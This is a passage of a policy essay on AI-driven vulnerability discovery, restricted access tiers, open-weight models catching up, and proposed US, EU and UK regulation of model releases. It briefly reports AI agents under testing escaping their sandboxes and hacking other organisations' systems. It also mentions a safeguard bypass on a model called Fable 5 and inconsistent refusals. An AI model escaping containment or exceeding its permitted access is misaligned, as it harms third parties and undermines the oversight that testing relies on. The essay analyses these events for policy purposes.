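However, the count of patches is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The records also had problems. Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in August, while the ledger showed only 202. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates.

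Companies fixed their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

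This comparison weakens the argument that tiers speed up repairs. Companies with staff could fix thousands of flaws using a public model, while volunteers could not keep up with the flaws they already had. Anthropic's funding may help open-source maintainers more than access to Mythos does.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and nobody has published how many of the 629 patches have reached most users. Hurrying can cause new problems. Cloudflare let the model write some patches and found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of learning about a flaw, which would mean skipping any tests that take a day.

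### How long did the lead last?

Anthropic forecast in June that other companies would catch up with Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was close behind from the start. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, and that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead. By September, OpenAI had a model it rated at its own highest level of cyber danger. But OpenAI also restricts its models, so its progress did not give criminals the same tools.

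The lag between frontier and open-weight models matters more. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The table shows four comparisons.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short cyber tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
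| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time, on combined benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on three simulated networks | About 5 months | UK AISI |

The third row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the fourth from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). The five months run from the launch of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi's weights. The gap is seven months if counted from Mythos Preview.

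In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 on tasks including exploit development (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot may have closed much of the gap by autumn, but the two results come from different tests. A model can be good at moving through a simulated network and still be worse than Mythos at writing exploits for difficult flaws.

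The December tests are nevertheless bad news for anyone relying on a long head start. Neither model completed the hardest of the new networks, but these had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to remove any safeguards. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

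So one company did this about a month before the earliest date Anthropic had forecast, and did it without effective safeguards, which was what Anthropic had feared most. It is not yet known whether *many* companies will do the same, as Anthropic predicted.

Defenders still have a lead when an open-weight model catches up with one particular closed model, because by then they have a newer one. By November, approved defenders could use Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of tasks that models can complete. At that rate, a five-month lead lets defenders' models complete tasks about twice as long as attackers' models can. But attackers don't need the best model if the flaws an older one can find are still unpatched.

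### Are attackers already benefiting?

By mid-2026, attackers had used few of the flaws that AI found. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to AI. Researchers had confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. Garrity tracked 126 published flaws found through Anthropic's work, and attackers had used one of them, in the publishing system Ghost.

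If attackers would have exploited 1.3% of the 629 open-source flaws that maintainers patched, the patches prevented the exploitation of roughly eight flaws. If Mythos-class tools made attackers ten times as likely to exploit a flaw, the number would be roughly 80. Neither estimate includes the partners' own software, where most of the benefit may lie, because Anthropic's May update did not give a total for the flaws the partners fixed.

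Other evidence from the same period is mixed:

- Garrity found that the number of vulnerabilities attackers used within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year, even though far more flaws were published.
- The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.
- Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, also reported that attackers were exploiting new flaws faster.
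- Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most attackers who used AI were improving familiar methods, not running fully autonomous attacks.

Garrity concluded that giving defenders better models was more likely to help them than to help attackers, and that the danger had been overhyped. That was a reasonable reading of the first half of the year, when no open-weight model matched Mythos, but it has little bearing on the period since November.

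In the longer run, the balance may depend more on how software is built than on who finds a flaw first. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times in recent years by altering basic objects that its privileged code relied on. Mozilla changed the design to lock these objects by default. When it later read the logs of its AI searches for flaws, it saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed. The single design change had blocked this whole class of attack, including any attacks that relied on undiscovered flaws.

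### Ways around the tiers

Even while no open-weight model is good enough, attackers can try to gain access to a restricted one, for example by stealing an approved user's login. Garrity reports that attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, collected credentials, probably including ones for OpenAI and Claude. He does not report that any of these gave access to a restricted model, but the theft shows that logins for AI services are worth stealing.

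The risk of a stolen login grows with the number of approved organisations. If each of 200 organisations independently had a 1% chance of losing a login in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. A stolen login is less serious than leaked weights because the developer can close the account. Short-lived keys and hardware logins also make stolen credentials less useful.

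Approved customers can themselves be a risk, as US officials feared with the South Korean telecommunications company. The model itself does little to prevent misuse by a customer. The Glasswing version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of public models, and Cloudflare found its refusals inconsistent. In one case, the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

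Other attackers don't use the restricted tier. The Chinese group behind the 2025 attacks needed only its own harness and ordinary access to Claude. Access tiers control only the model, but Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger increasingly comes from the whole system, including the harness, the tools and how much the model may do unsupervised. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it has an interest in the threat looking large. But Mozilla and Cloudflare both got much better results from the same kind of model after improving the software around it, which supports the argument.

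Access tiers also do not protect against accidents during testing. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's working systems. OpenAI now runs that test in a more isolated environment, with strict monitoring. No customer took part in this incident or in the one at UK AISI, so stricter vetting of customers would have made no difference.

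Holding a model back could even make this kind of accident more likely. The longer a powerful model stays with developers and government testers, the more of its use happens with safeguards turned off.

### What would have happened without tiers?

Judging what the tiers achieved requires estimating what would have happened in 2026 if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights had leaked. GLM-5.3, which he considered equal to Mythos, had been available to download for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm.

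Critical vulnerabilities in widely used software then appeared in a rush that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

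The quiet month after GLM-5.3 came out is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers take time to adopt new tools. Defenders had also spent months fixing flaws before the release, so the calm could mean that Mythos was never very dangerous or that the head start had worked. Black October is just as ambiguous, because a surge in disclosed flaws can come from defenders finding them first, which is what the tiers were supposed to achieve.

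An open release in April would also have helped defenders outside Glasswing, who had to wait until October to apply for Mythos. Any estimate of the benefit of restricting access has to subtract the flaws they would have found and fixed in those six months.

Anthropic admitted partners in stages, which makes better evidence possible. Researchers could compare attacks on software that the first partners scanned in April with attacks on similar software that later partners began scanning in June. But Anthropic has not named the later partners, and it favoured high-impact code, which is also the code attackers most want to break.

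For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details once they are public. When criminals exploit a new vulnerability, researchers may later be able to use the ledger to establish whether Anthropic already knew about it and how long a patch had been pending. Garrity has already found 18 flaws that someone else had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The more often others find the same flaws independently, the more likely attackers can find them too.

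## Who should decide whether a model is released?

In the United States, developers still decide whether to release a model. Officials can ask to test it first, and in June 2026 they used export law to force two models off the market after launch. Anthropic and some members of Congress want a regulator with clear legal power to block dangerous models. Three proposals to create such a regulator were before Congress in early December, and the European Commission has had a similar power since August. Some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can reverse.

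### The developer alone

The case for letting the developer decide is that its staff know the model best, having followed it through training, and can act fastest, since they can add a filter or switch the model off within hours. Developers have also sometimes been stricter than any rule required. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

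In September, President Trump said AI companies should police themselves. Six companies signed an accord the same day, but it set no deadlines. On 3 December, they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

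The last commitment is weaker because the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). All the commitments are voluntary, and none sets a date by which the auditors must finish. Even if an auditor found that a company had broken its own rules, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

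Representative Sara Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" when she and two colleagues outlined their bill in November. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) draws a lesson from social media, arguing that Congress left those companies to regulate themselves and failed.

The developer's incentives are a problem even if its managers are honest and careful. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cost the company $300 million in sales and cut the chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage by one percentage point. The delay would prevent an average of $500 million in damage. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, the delay would save it only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to launch on time.

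The largest developers don't ask to decide alone whether their models are released. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. These positions may be sincere, but rules are also easier to follow for a company that already has a safety department and a legal team than for a new competitor.

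### The developer with voluntary government review

Under the framework that the White House completed in August, officials may test a model before release, but the developer decides whether to release it. The administration was able to set up the framework in two months without Congress, and it can revise it as models change. Security agencies can also test for attack methods that a company doesn't know about.

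Some developers have cooperated. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 but said that limiting a launch to approved partners should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI objected to the limits on its customers but not to the testing. Every customer benefits if officials test a model and find it safe enough, but when officials approve customers one at a time, they also influence which businesses get ahead of their competitors.

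### Objections to an unpublished framework

People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation have criticised the White House for not publishing the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and said the country can't regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, said a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it.

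Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, expects the process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. He called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Conner, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, also calls the system de facto licensing.

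Federal agencies normally publish a proposed standard and invite comments before adopting it. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that nobody will be able to comment on the classified benchmark in this way. The firm adds that a foreign developer might get into trouble with its own government for giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

A developer that declines to take part could also face legal risk. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become "de facto standards of care", the level of caution expected of a responsible company. If criminals used an unreviewed model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could ask why its developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted.

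Smaller developers fear that the process favours established companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Those companies could ask what the rules meant and argue for changes. Developers of open-weight models, which the framework reportedly excludes, also worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some of these developers don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

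A developer that disagrees with a finding has no published way to appeal, and informal decisions leave room for political favour. In November, the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to the story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It doesn't mean that anyone changed a test result, but a developer out of favour with the president would have reason to distrust a bad result, and its competitors might doubt a good one.

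Officials reply that nobody has to take part and that the executive order doesn't authorise mandatory licences. They have said little about secrecy, except that the framework is unclassified. Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to ask for the administration's policy on "limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

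The point about licensing is legally correct, but it does little to reassure a developer that remembers the June export controls. There is also a good argument for secrecy, but it applies to only part of the framework. The NSA could keep its hacking tests classified, just as a school keeps exam questions secret so that students can't memorise the answers, while the White House published who decides, how long they have, what happens after a bad result and how a developer can object. Since the framework is unclassified, it is hard to see what publishing those parts would endanger.

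### A regulator that can say no

Anthropic proposed an alternative on the day the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said the law should let the government block unsafe releases, under an open and fair procedure with clear rules and decisions based on technical evidence. The company had an interest in criticising the June order, but it also accepted that officials could stop it from selling a product, as long as Congress wrote the rules.

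Congress could require a regulator to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, which would address most of the complaints about the current framework. A statute would also apply to developers that don't want to cooperate. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that this work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

A regulator can still be too slow, or too short of expert staff to contradict the company it is testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines a blueprint published in June that would make evaluation before release mandatory but let the developer release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The paper concludes that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model. If CAISI could evaluate three models in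 the time developers finished five, two would be released unexamined.

Giving the regulator unlimited time would solve that problem, but understaffing would then delay safe models too. The blueprint relies on private assessors to share the work. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers. A private assessor would need to build the same expertise and might hope for repeat business from the companies it examines.

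### Three proposals in Congress

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table's trigger for the FRONTIER Act comes from *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version of the bill, before Trahan revised it.

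| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Rep. Maloy, Republican |
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations (July version) | Release of an advanced model | Use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
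| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval for every covered release | Commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

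The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system, which keeps a covered model off the market until the regulator approves it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the other two, the government has to act to stop a release. The difference matters a lot when the regulator is overloaded, because an unanswered application keeps a model off the market only under the MONITOR Act.

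Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version counts the operations in the original training run and in any later substantial modification, so a company that heavily retrained someone else's open-weight model could be covered. That version also has higher tiers for developers that spent more on AI over the previous 36 months. One supporter, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office, said this would let smaller companies build new technology without needless red tape.

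A count of training operations is a crude measure of danger. An efficiently trained model could be very good at hacking and still fall below the limit, while a harmless model that only writes stories could exceed it. But developers can calculate the count before they start training, whereas they can't work out in advance how a model will score on the NSA's classified benchmark.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it widely, and the model would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

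The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. In the example of the $300 million delay, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would save $500 million on average by waiting, so it would wait. Liability doesn't require officials to predict which model will cause harm. It works less well for a disaster so large that the company would go bankrupt before paying for it.

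The draft's main weakness is how slowly most of it would take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the doubling rate that UK AISI estimated for cyber tasks, by the time the evaluators started work, models could complete tasks about 14 times as long as they could at the start of those 18 months.

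None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

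Only months earlier, Congress was considering the opposite. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. Scott Peters, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the July version for setting uniform standards instead of leaving them to fifty states. A single national rule is cheaper to follow, but it could leave Californians with less protection if the federal regulator is weak.

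Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the July bill, has not formally joined the revised one. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only bipartisan proposal, with one Republican. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, but President Trump could veto anything they pass.

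### European powers and the British proposal

The European Union already has much of the authority that American lawmakers are debating. The Next Web reported that since 2 August the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

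Unlike the MONITOR Act, the EU's law doesn't make developers wait for approval before each release. The Commission intervenes when it thinks a provider has broken the rules. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. These would be its first interventions against the leading American developers. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

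Those accidents happened during testing, which some lawyers argue falls under the law's research exemption, according to The Next Web. If they are right, a regulator with strong powers over a finished product could have none over the experiment in which the damage occurred. The SAFE draft is meant to avoid this gap by covering use inside the company.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a bill, Business Quarter reported.

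A G20 agreement would have one advantage over any national law because China is a member of the group. A promise to disclose incidents could also give regulators evidence they now get only when a company volunteers it. But none of the four subjects gives anyone authority to stop a release. If the compact sets only principles, each country will still need a law or a cooperative developer to put them into practice.

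### Open publication

Supporters of open-weight models don't trust any gatekeeper to control access. If anyone can download a model, a government can't reserve it for friendly companies, and foreign customers can't suddenly lose it. Open release therefore avoids the concentration of power that Irene Solaiman warned about. Independent researchers can also study an open model without asking for access, and they may find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

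No one yet knows how much damage Mythos-class open models will do. Even Nathan Lambert, who had played down the danger, has become less comfortable doing so. The argument for openness is much stronger for a model whose worst use is tolerable than for one that can take over company networks without help.

Publishing a model also leaves the release decision with the developer, who makes it, usually alone, and only once. An open model is therefore an extreme case of trusting the developer.

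A national regulator could stop an American company such as Meta from publishing a model's weights. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could also cover a Chinese company with American customers, because it defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a large enough model. Enforcing an order against that company would be much harder, and people could still download the weights from servers abroad.

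### A bypass three days after launch

A closed model can pass all its developer's tests and go on sale, only for outside researchers to find a way around its safeguards three days later, which is roughly what happened to Fable 5.

| Who decides | What can happen on the third day | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | It investigates, then tightens the safeguards or withdraws the model | It underrates a problem that would be expensive to fix |
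| Developer with voluntary review | Officials can ask for changes, but need another legal power to insist | They use a power designed for something else, as in June |
| Regulator with power in statute | It can order a halt if the legal standard is met | It is too slow, or reacts too strongly to a minor fault |
| Open publication | The developer can publish a corrected version | The original remains in use |

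More testing before launch might not have helped. Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. A licensing body with the same results would probably have approved the model. The important question in this case is when someone should be able to withdraw a model already on sale.

Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. This argument is persuasive when a bypass reveals a few minor, already known flaws, but it would be a poor reason to keep selling a model after someone had published a universal jailbreak online. A good law would therefore have to distinguish between these cases, for example by considering how much the bypass adds to existing tools, as the scale that Anthropic and its partners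 are drafting does.

The SAFE outline comes close to this. Jacobs describes its emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Fable bypass would probably not have met that test on the facts Anthropic published, though officials may have had other evidence. The draft would give the power to the commerce secretary, the same official who sent the June letter, so any improvement would have to come from the legal standard and the "due process" its sponsors promise.

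Appeals would also have to be quick. Anthropic's models were off the market for 18 days, and an ordinary lawsuit can take much longer. Congress could make an emergency order expire after a week or two unless the regulator showed its evidence to a judge. Officials could then act within hours against a dangerous bypass, and a developer whose model had a harmless bypass would not have to negotiate to put it back on the market.

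The researchers' discovery would hardly matter for an open-weight model, because users could have removed the safeguards on the first day. Whoever approves the release of such a model has to judge what people could do with it without safeguards.
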